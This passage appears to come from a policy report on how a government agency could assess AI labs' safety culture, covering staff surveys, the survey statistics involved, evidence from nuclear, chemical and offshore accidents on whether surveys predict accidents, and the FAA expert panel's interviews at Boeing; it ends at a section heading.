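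An outsider also can't tell from the number of disclosures which lab is safest. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach because it went back through old runs after July. A lab that never searched would have had nothing to disclose and would look better in a simple count. Reports could also rise when a lab starts searching properly, as they did at British Airways, without the lab becoming more dangerous.

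More disclosures can also mean more accidents, so assessors need further information to interpret an increase. They should ask how many runs the lab reviewed, how severe each incident was, how long it went unnoticed, and who found it. It is a good sign if the lab's own staff find most incidents, and find them sooner each quarter. Hugging Face announced its breach three days before OpenAI's alarm went off. If outsiders keep noticing incidents first, a longer list of disclosures should not reassure assessors. An agency comparing two labs' totals should give both labs the same period to search and the same definition of an incident.

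## Surveying the staff

Records leave out some of what an assessor needs to know, such as a concern that an engineer decided not to raise. An anonymous survey can reach everyone at a lab within a few weeks and give some idea of how often staff keep concerns to themselves. Labs have promised few such surveys. Among the frameworks that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored, only xAI's includes a staff survey, and it concerns future AI developments. The EU's Code of Practice mentions anonymous surveys, but a lab that surveys its own staff can choose the questions and withhold bad results.

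### Who runs the survey and holds the answers

The agency or its assessor should therefore commission the survey and hire an outside firm to run it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did something similar with its own staff. Its Office of the Inspector General, rather than its managers, hired an independent contractor for the *2012 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2013).

The contractor should have no other business with the lab. After the Columbia accident, NASA hired a consulting firm, BST, to survey its employees and help change its culture. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) presented the survey results along with a three-year program that BST would help carry out, and BST planned to repeat the survey to measure progress. At NASA's Glenn Research Center, scores improved on every scale between February and September, and managers'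 scores rose more than other employees', according to ISHN's *NASA's Safety Culture*. The improvement may have been real, since BST had started with the managers. But managers had also had the most opportunity to learn which answers BST wanted, and BST was evaluating a program it had helped run.

According to NASA's safety culture handbook (2015), a local safety representative analyzes the answers to each center's regular survey and briefs the center's director, who decides whether the other senior staff see the presentation. NASA compares each center only with the average of all centers, to encourage honest answers. This arrangement works for a director who wants to improve, but a regulator needs results that the head of a lab cannot withhold.

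The contractor should keep the individual answers until an agreed date, then delete them. The agency should receive results by group and be able to order further analysis, because a summary can leave out a lot. The experts who assessed Boeing for the FAA, for example, reanalyzed seven surveys. The lab should see only results for groups large enough that no one can be identified.

An agency also has to decide how often to repeat the survey. NASA's *Safety and Mission Assurance (SMA) Audits, Reviews, and Assessments* (2025), an interim directive, set a nominal interval of two years, down from three, and suggested an extra survey when a center gets new leaders. A lab can release several generations of models in two years, so a yearly survey would be more useful. BST warned that safety climate often improves quickly after a serious incident while the underlying culture stays much the same, so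 results from a survey right after an accident may look too good.

### Whom to ask

At most labs, the agency should invite all staff rather than a sample. *Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture Version 2.0* (Sorra, Yount and colleagues, 2019), a guide for US hospitals, recommends a sample of at least 700 for organizations with 1,300 to 3,999 staff. At a lab with 3,000 staff, including 150 who work on safety, a random sample of 700 would include about 35 safety staff. If half of them replied, the agency would have 17 or 18 responses from the group best placed to see problems.

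The survey should include contractors too. BST left them out, and NASA employees repeatedly asked its interviewers about the omission and told them that contractors were a key part of the agency's culture. NASA's center surveys include them. At a lab, contractors may test models or review flagged conversations, so they may have more to report than employees do. They may also have more reason to keep quiet, because they can often lose their jobs more easily.

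Hospitals following the guide by Sorra and colleagues remove former staff from the survey list. That makes sense for a hospital trying to improve its daily work, but an agency doing the same would miss anyone who resigned over safety. The agency should invite everyone who left in the past year, using personal email addresses from the lab's payroll records, and report their answers separately. Some will have grievances and others will work for a competitor, so the agency should interpret their answers carefully, but a large difference between their answers and those of current staff on the same team is worth investigating.

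The survey should also include executives, because they may see the company differently from other staff. In BST's survey of NASA, executives averaged 3.82 out of 5 on the scale for whether the agency cared about its employees, while staff without management duties averaged 3.07. But on whether employees reported incidents, managers averaged lower than staff without management duties (3.71 versus 4.08).

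### Protecting people in small teams

Sorra and colleagues distinguish anonymous surveys, in which nobody can link an answer to a person, from confidential ones, in which the administrators can but promise not to reveal who said what. Staff may be more comfortable with anonymity, but the administrators then cannot tell who has not replied. A compromise is to send each person a link that works once and carries only a code for their group. The contractor keeps its record of used links separate from the answers, so it can send reminders and prevent anyone from answering twice.

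Lab staff will look for flaws in a survey's privacy promises. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, surveys staff at six AI companies. It promises "no metadata collection" but tells participants that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to help catch impostors. There may be an innocent explanation, but an engineer who spots the contradiction might close the page. An agency should publish exactly what its contractor records. It should also host the survey outside the lab's network, as NASA does with its own, and encourage people to answer on personal devices.

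The hospital guide rules out any report with fewer than 10 respondents, separate results for a category with fewer than five, and results for a question that fewer than three people answered. These limits are a good start, but managers can still learn what small groups or individuals said. If the lab sees results for a department of 12 and for nine of its members, it can work out the average of the other three by subtraction. And if all five members of a team say they fear retaliation, the manager knows what each of them said.

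Merging the results of small teams keeps the lab from identifying individual respondents, but it can hide the results of the team that matters most, such as six people who test models for dangerous abilities. The assessor should see that team's results separately and give the lab only the merged figure. Written comments need even more protection, because a manager may recognize someone's style, and a language model could help identify the author by comparing a comment with thousands of workplace messages. The assessor should paraphrase comments before the lab sees them.

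### Three established surveys

The nuclear industry has one of the best-documented surveys. Morrow, Koves and Barnes surveyed staff at 63 US nuclear power sites in 2010 to compare their answers with safety records (*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, 2014). They invited about 100 randomly chosen people per site, and 48 percent responded. The table compares their survey with NASA's two.

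| | NASA center surveys | BST survey for NASA | Morrow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could answer | Civil servants and contractors | NASA and Jet Propulsion Laboratory employees, but no other contractors | A random sample that included long-term contractors |
| Length | About 25 questions | 11 groups of questions, plus about 30 written for NASA | 110 statements, later cut to 60 |
| Answers | Mostly a five-point scale, with space for comments | Five-point scale | Seven-point scale, plus "do not know" |
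| Sample statement | "I am comfortable discussing unsafe conditions without fear of reprisal" | "Agency leadership's actions are consistent with their words on mission safety" | "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" |

NASA's center surveys show why plain wording matters. In the first round, which began in 2009, 15 of the 16 general questions asked people to rate their work area, department or center on one of five named qualities, such as its "Just Culture". Employees who didn't know the term had to guess, and in later rounds NASA added statements about ordinary experience, such as whether people know how to report a safety concern. The change improved the survey but made it harder to compare with earlier rounds. For hospitals, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Hospital Survey Version 2.0* recommends leaving the word "culture" out of the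 survey's title because some Americans take it to mean ethnicity or race.

In the first three rounds of NASA's survey, agreement or a high rating was always the favorable answer, so someone who gave the top answer to every question looked like a satisfied employee. Hospitals mix in negative statements, such as "Hospital management seems interested in patient safety only after an adverse event happens". Anyone who strongly agrees with both the positive and the negative statements probably isn't reading them.

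An assessor learns little from survey statements that almost everyone agrees with. The nuclear staff averaged 6.54 out of 7 on statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". They averaged 5.07 on statements about management's commitment to safety, and those scores varied much more between sites. An assessor therefore learns more by asking staff what their managers do than by asking whether they themselves are responsible.

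Before using a question, the agency should ask a few people to explain what it means to them. AHRQ did this with hospital staff, then tried the draft survey on more than 4,300 people in 25 hospitals and kept the questions that performed best. Morrow and colleagues dropped statements that many people skipped or answered with "do not know", that nearly duplicated others, or that had little relation to the rest. An agency cannot try its questions on thousands of lab employees, but it could interview a dozen former employees of several labs. They would probably say that "safety" can mean anything from preventing catastrophe to stopping a chatbot from swearing. The survey should define the word at the top, as BST did with "mission safety".

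### Draft questions for a lab

Staff would rate these eight statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a separate box for "don't know or doesn't apply". Four of the statements are worded so that agreement is a bad sign.

| Statement | What it is meant to detect |
|---|---|
| I know who could stop a dangerous training run tonight. | Unclear halt authority. Interviewers can later ask for the name. |
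| In the past year, my team cut a planned safety test short to meet a deadline. (Agreement is bad) | Schedule pressure |
| People who argue for delaying a release pay for it later. (Agreement is bad) | Quiet retaliation, such as worse projects or reviews |
| The last time I reported a safety concern, somebody told me what came of it. | A speak-up channel that swallows reports |
| My team has safety rules that nobody expects us to follow. (Agreement is bad) | Normalization of deviance |
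| The people who receive alerts about our models have time to read them. | Overloaded monitoring staff |
| In the past year, senior leaders changed a decision because of safety evidence. | Leaders who hear warnings but don't act on them |
| Colleagues keep quiet about problems that could lower the company's value. (Agreement is bad) | The effect of employees' shares on candor |

Most of these questions are about events or colleagues, because people may find it easier to report what happened on their team than to accuse their employer or admit their own silence. "Don't know" answers can also be informative. If most of the safety team can't say whether leaders changed any decision in a year, either leaders changed none or nobody told the team.

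### What an average can hide

Suppose that in the lab of 3,000, 90 percent of the 2,850 people outside the safety team answer a question favorably, but only half of the 150 safety staff do. The overall favorable rate is then 88 percent, which the lab could truthfully advertise without mentioning the safety staff's result. The agency should therefore decide before the survey which groups it will report separately, so that nobody can choose the flattering ones afterward.

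Missing answers also make the results uncertain. Suppose 90 of the 150 safety staff reply to a statement and 72 of them agree. That is 80 percent of those who replied, but the share of all safety staff who agree could be anywhere from 48 percent (72 of 150), if the other 60 all disagree, to 88 percent (132 of 150), if they all agree. The assessor can't narrow that range without further evidence.

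The width of that range in percentage points equals the percentage of people who didn't answer, here 40. In BST's survey, 45 percent of NASA's federal employees responded, but only 14 percent of staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory did. Even if every respondent at the laboratory had agreed with a statement, the share of all staff there who agreed could have been anywhere from 14 to 100 percent.

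The extremes are unlikely, but the range helps an assessor see how much a conclusion depends on people who didn't reply. To establish that at least 70 percent of the 150 agree, the agency needs 105 people who agree. It has 72, so 33 of the 60 who didn't reply would also have to agree.

An assessor can look for signs of how people who don't respond to a survey differ from those who do. BST compared the first tenth of its responses with the last tenth, assuming that people who need several reminders resemble those who never reply. The only significant difference was that the early group rated management's credibility slightly lower (3.28 against 3.37). BST also checked that respondents resembled the whole workforce in age, job and length of service. These results are mildly reassuring, but people who are too frightened to answer may differ from those who answer late.

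### Measuring agreement within a team

Two teams of 20 people can give a favorable statement the same average rating on a scale of 1 to 5 even when their answers are very different. If five people on the first team answer 3, ten answer 4 and five answer 5, the average is 4. The second team also averages 4 if nine people answer 5, eight answer 4 and three answer 1, but those three strongly disagree with their colleagues.

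The agreement index makes the difference visible:

r = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the team's answers, the average squared distance from their mean, and σ² is the variance to expect if people answered at random. On a five-point scale, random answers average 3, and the squared distances of the five possible answers from 3 are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. Their average is 2, so σ² is 2.

The first team's variance is 0.5, which gives r = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. The second team's is 1.8, which gives r = 1 − 1.8/2 = 0.10. An r of 1 means everyone gave the same answer, and an r of 0 means the answers are as scattered as random ones. The value can fall below 0 if a team splits into opposing camps.

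When people in a group give very different answers to a survey question, the average does not describe a shared view, and the assessor should look for the reason. Those whose answers differ from the rest might work the night shift, report to a different manager, or have raised a concern that went badly. They might also have misread the question, which is more likely if agreement on it is low in every group. An assessor who dismisses them as outliers could be ignoring the only people who have tried the channel for raising concerns.

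High agreement can be a bad sign, since a team may agree that its manager punishes dissent, or its members may all repeat what someone told them to say. The index also tends to overstate agreement. Most people lean toward the favorable end of a scale even when they share no real opinion, so their answers are less scattered than random ones.

The same issue arises when assessors compare whole companies. Morrow and colleagues used a related statistic, the intraclass correlation, to check that answers from the same site were similar enough to average. By the usual standard, the site averages were stable for the survey's overall score but for only four of its nine parts. An agency that ranks labs on a single part of a survey should first run this check on that part.

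### How surveys go wrong

Coaching staff on their answers can be hard to distinguish from legitimately encouraging them to take part. Sorra and colleagues advise hospital leaders to promote the survey, because support from the top raises the response rate. A lab's managers may likewise urge people to answer, but they should not suggest what to say. To detect coaching, the agency can read the lab's briefings about the survey, and the contractor can count people who gave the same answer to every statement, whether it was worded positively or negatively. A cleverly coached employee will pass that test, so the survey should include some questions whose answers can be checked against records. If a whole team denies cutting any test short but the release files list two that were, the assessor should also doubt the team's other answers.

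Fear is common enough in AI companies that an assessor should expect it. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". One sign of fear in a survey is how many people refuse to identify their unit. In BST's survey of NASA, 2.6 percent refused, and their scores averaged 0.25 points lower than NASA's as a whole. The gap was 0.41 on management's credibility. BST called this a "red flag", although the median share who withheld their unit in its other surveys was 8.8 percent. An assessor should make the same comparison, and should assume that some people were too worried to reply at all.

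Survey fatigue makes people skip questions, give up halfway or tick anything to finish. One nuclear site asked to be left out of the 2010 survey because it was already taking part in another. The agency should ask what other surveys the lab has planned before choosing dates. The contractor can easily check for fatigue by shuffling the order of the questions. If people skip a question more often when it comes near the end, the survey is too long. The eight statements above, with a few questions about role and length of service, should take about five minutes.

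Loyal employees may believe in the company's mission and want to protect it from a hostile regulator. AIWI tries to remove that motive by promising not to compare or rank companies, so that favorable answers don't benefit an employer. An agency that uses the results to award a contract cannot honestly make that promise. Instead, it can compare current staff's answers with those of recent leavers from the same teams, and general praise with answers about specific events. If people rate the company highly on safety but also report ignored rules and shortened tests, the assessor should give more weight to the reported events than to the ratings.

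Shares create a similar problem with more money involved. An employee whose shares are worth more than her house has good reason not to help a regulator delay a launch. The survey can ask people which of three broad bands their holdings fall into, so that the assessor can compare the answers of people with large and small holdings. The people compared must have the same type of job and length of service, because senior people usually own more and, as at NASA, may also see the organization more favorably. The assessor can also compare employees with contractors who do similar work and own no shares. The agency should avoid surveying staff just before they can sell shares.

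For the most sensitive questions, a list experiment hides each person's answer even from the contractor. Half the staff, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have kept quiet about a safety problem because raising it could hurt the company". If the first half averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30 percent of the staff have kept quiet. Even with 500 replies in each half and a typical spread of answers, the estimate could easily be off by 12 percentage points, so the method can work for a whole lab but not for a safety team of 150.

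## Whether culture surveys predict accidents

In most studies, workplaces whose staff rate safety highly have somewhat fewer accidents. But the relationship is too weak for an agency to conclude much about a single company from its survey score, and most of the evidence concerns injuries to workers rather than disasters. Some organizations have scored well shortly before an accident.

### What the pooled studies found

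Researchers usually express the relationship between survey scores and accident rates as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 0, a workplace's score doesn't help predict its accident rate. At −1, every one-point rise in score would come with the same drop in the accident rate. A meta-analysis pools many studies to get a more stable estimate than a single study can.

In a large 2009 meta-analysis of workplace safety, Christian and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.39 between safety climate and accidents or injuries across six studies of whole organizations, as Morrow and colleagues report. The correlation was only −0.14 for individual workers' opinions, perhaps because one person's answers also reflect temperament and luck.

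Many of these studies compared a survey with injuries that had already happened, so they did not test prediction. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated them from studies that counted injuries after the survey. In 11 comparisons of this second kind, covering 448 groups of workers, the correlation between safety climate and later injuries was −0.24. It varied widely between settings, with a likely range from −0.65 to 0.18, so in some workplaces a better score may go with slightly more injuries.

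Answers to questions about managers' commitment to safety correlated more strongly with injuries, at −0.30, and more consistently. An agency with room for only a few questions should therefore ask about managers. The surveys' correlation with injuries also weakened over longer periods, and the studies counted injuries over nine months on average.

A decade later, *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) still cited these two meta-analyses, among others, for the statement that climate is "a robust predictor of safety outcomes". That is a fair description of the average, but less so of any particular workplace.

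### Nuclear and chemical plants

The 2010 survey of 63 US nuclear sites is more relevant to a regulator, because Morrow and colleagues could compare it with the plants' operating and inspection records. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that owned the survey data. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of performance for 2010 and again for 2011. The table gives seven of these measures.

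| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of the reactor | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations that staff took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that the NRC linked to wider weaknesses | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Level of NRC supervision | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
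| Injuries to staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

With 63 sites, a correlation between about −0.25 and 0.25 could easily be due to chance. The overall survey score had correlations outside that range with six of the 11 measures in the same year and seven in the next, but only three measures were on both lists. Results for parts of the survey were even less stable. Sites whose staff rated their training highly tended to have fewer emergency shutdowns in 2010 (−0.46), but the correlation was close to zero in 2011 (−0.09).

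Some of these measures overlap with what the survey was meant to assess. NRC inspectors use their judgment to link a finding to a wider weakness, so the correlation between their findings and the survey results is partly between two opinions of the same culture. Emergency shutdowns and chemical impurities don't have this problem.

Morrow and colleagues also report that the survey's nine parts together accounted for 52 percent of the variation between sites in allegations made in 2010. An official should discount such figures, because nine unrelated sets of random numbers would account for about 15 percent of the variation among 63 sites (9/62). For emergency shutdowns in 2011, the nine parts accounted for 20 percent of the variation before a correction for chance and 6 percent after it.

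In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) ran a similar comparison inside one multinational company that handles hazardous chemicals. They matched survey answers from 7,728 employees at 62 sites to the company's records of fires, spills and property damage for the year before the survey and the year after. The best predictor was how well staff thought their site did routine housekeeping, which had a correlation of −0.42 with the more serious of two grades of environmental incident in the following year.

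They also asked whether operators could act on a failed safety device, including by shutting equipment down. This is close to asking about halt authority, yet the answers had almost no relationship with environmental incidents (between −0.06 and 0.06). The power to stop work may matter mostly in rare emergencies, which the study could not examine, or staff may believe they can stop work when their managers would not let them.

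These results are also weaker evidence than they appear because Payne and colleagues tested many correlations. For environmental incidents alone, they calculated 96, of which seven passed the usual test of significance. Chance alone would produce about five. The housekeeping result is harder to dismiss because it accounted for four of the seven and also appeared for fires.

### What the numbers mean for one company

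Suppose the true correlation is −0.3, which is typical of these studies. Squaring it gives 0.09, so differences in scores account for about 9 percent of the variation in safety records. The rest comes from equipment, the nature of the work, luck and other factors.

Suppose an agency surveys 200 companies and divides them into a low-scoring half and a high-scoring half. If scores and safety records both follow a bell curve, about 60 of the 100 low scorers will have worse safety records than the typical company, and so will about 40 of the 100 high scorers. The scores would help the agency decide where to send its inspectors first, but a low score is a poor reason to refuse a contract to a particular lab, because about four in ten low scorers are safer than the typical company.

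A score is even less informative about very rare events. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 companies will have a disaster next year, and those 10 are twice as likely as the others to score badly on a survey (40 percent against 20). Four of the 10 will score badly, but so will 198 of the other 990. A company with a bad score then has a 2 percent chance of disaster (4 in 202), up from 1 percent before the survey. A good score lowers the chance only to about 0.75 percent (6 in 798). Nobody knows the real figures for AI labs, but any survey of modest accuracy would have the same difficulty.

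### Accidents also lower scores

People who see a colleague get hurt may reasonably conclude that their workplace is less safe than they thought. Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.29 between past injuries and a group's later safety climate, slightly stronger than the −0.24 between climate and later injuries. The difference is too small to matter much, and an earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, which mixed individuals with groups, found that the correlation between climate and later injuries was the stronger one. Injuries and safety climate probably influence each other.

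A clean record and a good survey score are therefore not independent evidence. Staff at a lab that has been lucky will tend to rate it as safe because nothing has gone wrong. After a public incident, staff may rate their lab lower even while it is fixing the cause, or rate it higher because managers have made a show of responding, as BST warned after its work at NASA.

Comparing survey results with later accidents doesn't fully solve this problem. A nuclear plant with a troublesome pump might have shut down often in both 2010 and 2011, and its staff might have rated its safety culture poorly in between. The survey would then appear to predict the second year's shutdowns, although the first year's shutdowns would have predicted them just as well. To rule this out, researchers have to check whether the survey improves a forecast based on the past record. The correlations from the nuclear study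 do not show whether it did.

### Who reports the results

In many studies, the same workers rate the safety climate and report how safely they behave. Someone in a good mood may give high marks to both. Morrow and colleagues cite correlations between 0.43 and 0.61 from meta-analyses of self-reported behavior, well above any they found for accidents. An agency should not rely on those figures if a consultant quotes them.

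This problem looks smaller for injuries. In the 2009 meta-analysis, a group's safety climate correlated more strongly with injuries in medical and government records (−0.42) than with injuries workers reported themselves (−0.21), though the second figure came from only two studies. Newer work has not always improved on the older designs. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (Min, Jang and colleagues, 2024), a study of Korean workers, also measured climate and injuries at a single point in time.

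Official injury records are also incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. A workplace where people are afraid to report injuries could therefore score badly on a culture survey but record few injuries, and a study that included it would underestimate how well the survey predicts accidents.

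Rewards can also distort the survey. If an agency required an average score of 4 out of 5 for its contracts, managers and employees would both have more reason to inflate the score. The nuclear survey had no pass mark, and Morrow and colleagues note that no established threshold separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. The correlations they measured might not hold if a license or contract depended on the answers.

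### Snorre Alpha and a Dutch helicopter squadron

In 2004, the Norwegian company Statoil lost control of a well on its Snorre Alpha platform in the North Sea, and gas escaped from the seabed. A helicopter evacuated the emergency response team, leaving 35 people aboard to fight the blowout, according to the company history site Equinor Industriminne. They regained control of the well. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) credit the crew's imagination for the recovery and attribute the blowout to a culture in which safety-critical work had become part of a drive to optimize business performance.

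Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture the year before the blowout. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the results with two investigations of the blowout, one of them by Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority, and concluded that such surveys have little predictive value. According to *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022), the survey missed the weaknesses that the investigators found, and its results suggested the opposite.

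In 2013, Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues surveyed an air force helicopter squadron in the Netherlands, and 31 of its 76 members replied. People chose among five descriptions of behavior, from the least to the most mature, without being told which was which, rather than rating statements from 1 to 5. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. Investigators named the way the squadron balanced safety against the mission and its approach to breaking rules as causes of the accident, although the squadron had scored as very mature in both areas.

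One likely explanation for both cases is the normalization of deviance, which can lead people to answer honestly that everyone follows the rules. This can happen without coaching or fear, so it is hard to detect even with a better questionnaire.

The Dutch survey did contain some hints. Of those who replied, 32 percent chose a description in which crews broke rules for operational advantage. Another 26 percent said that they could decide against a risky training flight but that nobody ever did. An interviewer could have asked them for examples.

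The two cases show that an organization can score well in areas where it is weak, but they don't show how often surveys fail. The researchers could write about them only because an accident followed, and few people would publish an article about a squadron that scored well and then had a year without an accident. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues also used their own judgment to decide which survey question matched each of the investigators' findings.

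### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. About a month earlier, Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects ships and offshore equipment, had surveyed the crew for the rig's owner, Transocean, and many of the answers were alarming.

Transocean commissioned the review after a series of serious accidents and near misses, and it covered four rigs and the company's Houston headquarters, according to Energy Voice (2010). About 43 percent of workers on the four rigs feared reprisals for reporting problems, and about 54 percent did on Deepwater Horizon. Nearly 40 percent across the rigs said the company typically investigated problems to assign blame.

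Workers also said that they often saw unsafe behavior and that drilling took priority over planned maintenance, according to a New York Times story excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. One pointed out that the nine-year-old rig had never been in dry dock.

Eblin Group's *Fear Kills* (2010) quotes a passage from the same newspaper reporting that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns. Yet more than half of the crew feared reprisals. Perhaps people felt free to mention a loose handrail to a supervisor but not to report a mistake to head office. An agency that had asked only whether people felt able to raise concerns would have been reassured.

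The survey therefore found real problems, and it rated Deepwater Horizon worse than the average of the four rigs, but it did not show that a disaster was coming. The complaints in these accounts concern blame, maintenance and behavior rather than the state of the well. Fear was also common on the other three rigs, which did not explode. And because the survey covered only Transocean, it could not show how BP made decisions about the well, just as an assessment of Boeing alone would have missed NASA's part in the Starliner failure.

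Transocean's injury record was far more misleading than the survey. Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety* reports that a spokesman said the rig had gone seven years without a lost-time incident, an injury that keeps someone off work.

### Injuries and disasters

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, later found that BP and Transocean had concentrated on preventing injuries to workers rather than blowouts, and had almost entirely ignored the lessons of two near misses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). Helmets and handrails prevent many injuries, but they don't prevent blowouts. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) makes the general point that most causes of large accidents have little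 to do with the hazards that occupational safety programs target.

This weakens the case for surveys, because most of the evidence for them concerns smaller accidents. In the nuclear study, neither staff injuries nor power lost to unplanned events was significantly related to any part of the survey in 2010, and the overall score was unrelated to injuries in both years. A plant's injury rate may therefore be a poor guide to how well it runs its reactor. The chemical company's worst incidents, such as those causing more than $150,000 in property damage, were so rare that Payne and colleagues had to leave them out.

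AI labs are an extreme case because their staff mostly sit at desks, so an agency would learn almost nothing from their injury rates. The harm the agency cares about would fall mainly on outsiders and might come from a single event unlike any before it. Smaller failures, such as an AI agent gaining access it should not have, are more relevant evidence, but they could mislead in the same way if large failures have different causes.

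### Using a survey to decide where to look

A survey that cannot certify a lab as safe can still help an assessor choose which teams to visit and what to ask. Morrow and colleagues say that a survey is only one indicator, not a full assessment. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, reached a similar conclusion after questionnaires and interviews at Norway's national rail administration gave different results. Rolfsen was a consultant and may have been biased, since interviews give consultants more work than questionnaires do, but the advice not to rely on a questionnaire alone is sound.

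Assessors should give a bad survey result more weight than a good one, because lab employees usually have more reason to flatter their company than to invent a problem. A team in a dispute with its manager may be an exception. If half of a monitoring team reports unread alerts, the assessor can check the alerts within a day. The assessor should still check a sample even when the whole team reports that all is well.

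Specific questions are also easier to act on than general ones. A manager can't tell from a low score for "culture" what to repair, but an inspector who sees a low score for preventing backlogs, one of the items that Payne and colleagues tested, knows to request the list of overdue work. The worker's remark about the dry dock was more useful than any percentage because somebody could have looked up the rig's maintenance history.

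An agency should not pass or fail a lab on a survey score alone. It can use a low score to justify a closer look, but it should not dismiss problems its assessors find in the lab's records because the score is high.

### The missing evidence on AI labs

None of these studies measured the culture of an AI developer and compared it with later incidents. The scorecards of labs' safety frameworks don't provide this evidence either, because they grade what companies write down without testing whether the grades predict anything. An agency that surveys a lab today is relying on evidence from power plants, factories and oil rigs, where the work changes more slowly and the hazards are better known.

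Researchers would need enough cases to measure the relationship for AI. If they surveyed 12 companies, the correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.58 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, which is nearly twice the typical figure. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, they would need about 85 cases. They could reach that number by comparing teams, for example eight from each of 12 labs, but 96 teams would provide less information than 96 separate companies because teams at the same lab share executives and models.

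The study would have to keep pace with the industry, so researchers could ask every team the same questions twice a year and count incidents over the following six months. Their analysis would include each team's earlier incident record. They should choose which questions and outcomes to compare before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick out the few matches that arise by chance among hundreds of comparisons.

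Measuring outcomes would be the hardest part. Labs would have to agree on what counts as an incident and how to rate its severity, and report how many training runs, tests and releases each team carried out, since a busy team has more chances to fail. Researchers would also need to know how hard each lab had searched for incidents. The best data would come from someone other than the team, such as outside reviewers who search a random sample of logs from every lab in the same way.

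Labs are unlikely to hand such data to a competitor or publish it. The nuclear industry had the same problem, and INPO shared its survey results with the NRC under a written agreement from 2007. An AI agency could propose a similar agreement, with an independent body holding the individual answers and incident records and giving the agency only the analysis. The labs would be more likely to answer honestly if the agreement barred the agency from using a team's answers against it during the study.

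## Interviewing staff and observing decisions

A survey can show that half of a monitoring team is afraid to report problems, but assessors have to talk to people to find out why. They can also learn how a lab's leaders treat a warning by being present when somebody raises one. The expert panel that assessed Boeing for the FAA relied heavily on interviews, and bank supervisors in the Netherlands have been observing boards at work since the early 2010s.

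### How the panel on Boeing worked

Congress ordered the review in Section 103 of a 2020 aviation safety law, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. The FAA lets Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on its behalf. More than 1,000 people do this work, and the law requires them to act independently of Boeing. Congress wanted to know whether Boeing could make reasonable decisions with that power. A similar question arises when an AI lab's own staff test its models for dangerous abilities.

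The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and split into three teams. One analyzed more than 100 procedures and policies, part of over 4,000 pages that Boeing supplied. Another classified the answers in seven existing surveys by Boeing and two labor unions as positive or negative on each matter that Congress had raised. The third conducted more than 250 interviews over 11 weeks, at six Boeing sites or remotely. Each interview lasted at least an hour, and the Boeing employees interviewed ranged from line workers to senior executives and a member of the board.

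The panel also interviewed FAA employees, including managers and the teams that oversee Boeing. Some described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled the FAA's oversight team without consulting it. As with Starliner, interviews with Boeing staff alone might have missed the government's part in the problem. An agency assessing a lab should therefore also interview its own officials who deal with the lab.

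### What the interviews revealed

The FAA panel observed a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. The panel repeatedly asked for evidence of the company's commitment to safety above all other priorities, but the material it received did not match Boeing's descriptions. One document showed that product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the annual incentive award for 2022.

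Panel members later gave the Senate examples, recorded in *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (Cantwell, 2024). Javier de Luis, an MIT lecturer whose sister died in one of the crashes, said the panel asked in every interview which safety metric people were working toward. The interviewees looked like "deer in the headlights", he said, although they knew their production metrics. Tracy Dillinger, who manages safety culture at NASA, said that in one survey 95 percent of respondents did not know who the company's chief of safety was.

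Boeing set up a reporting portal called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to raise concerns with their managers. That may work well under a good manager, but the panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved these reports, and people who made one did not always learn the outcome.

The findings on retaliation show most clearly what interviews can add to documents. In 2021, Boeing moved the employees who act for the FAA into an organization separate from the design engineers, to protect them from pressure. The panel agreed that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still punish people through their salaries or their furlough ranking, which influences whom the company sends home when work runs short. Some employees said that after they raised concerns, their leaders treated them differently or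 changed their assignments. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, which an assessor could not have learned from the new organization chart.

### Weaknesses in the panel's method

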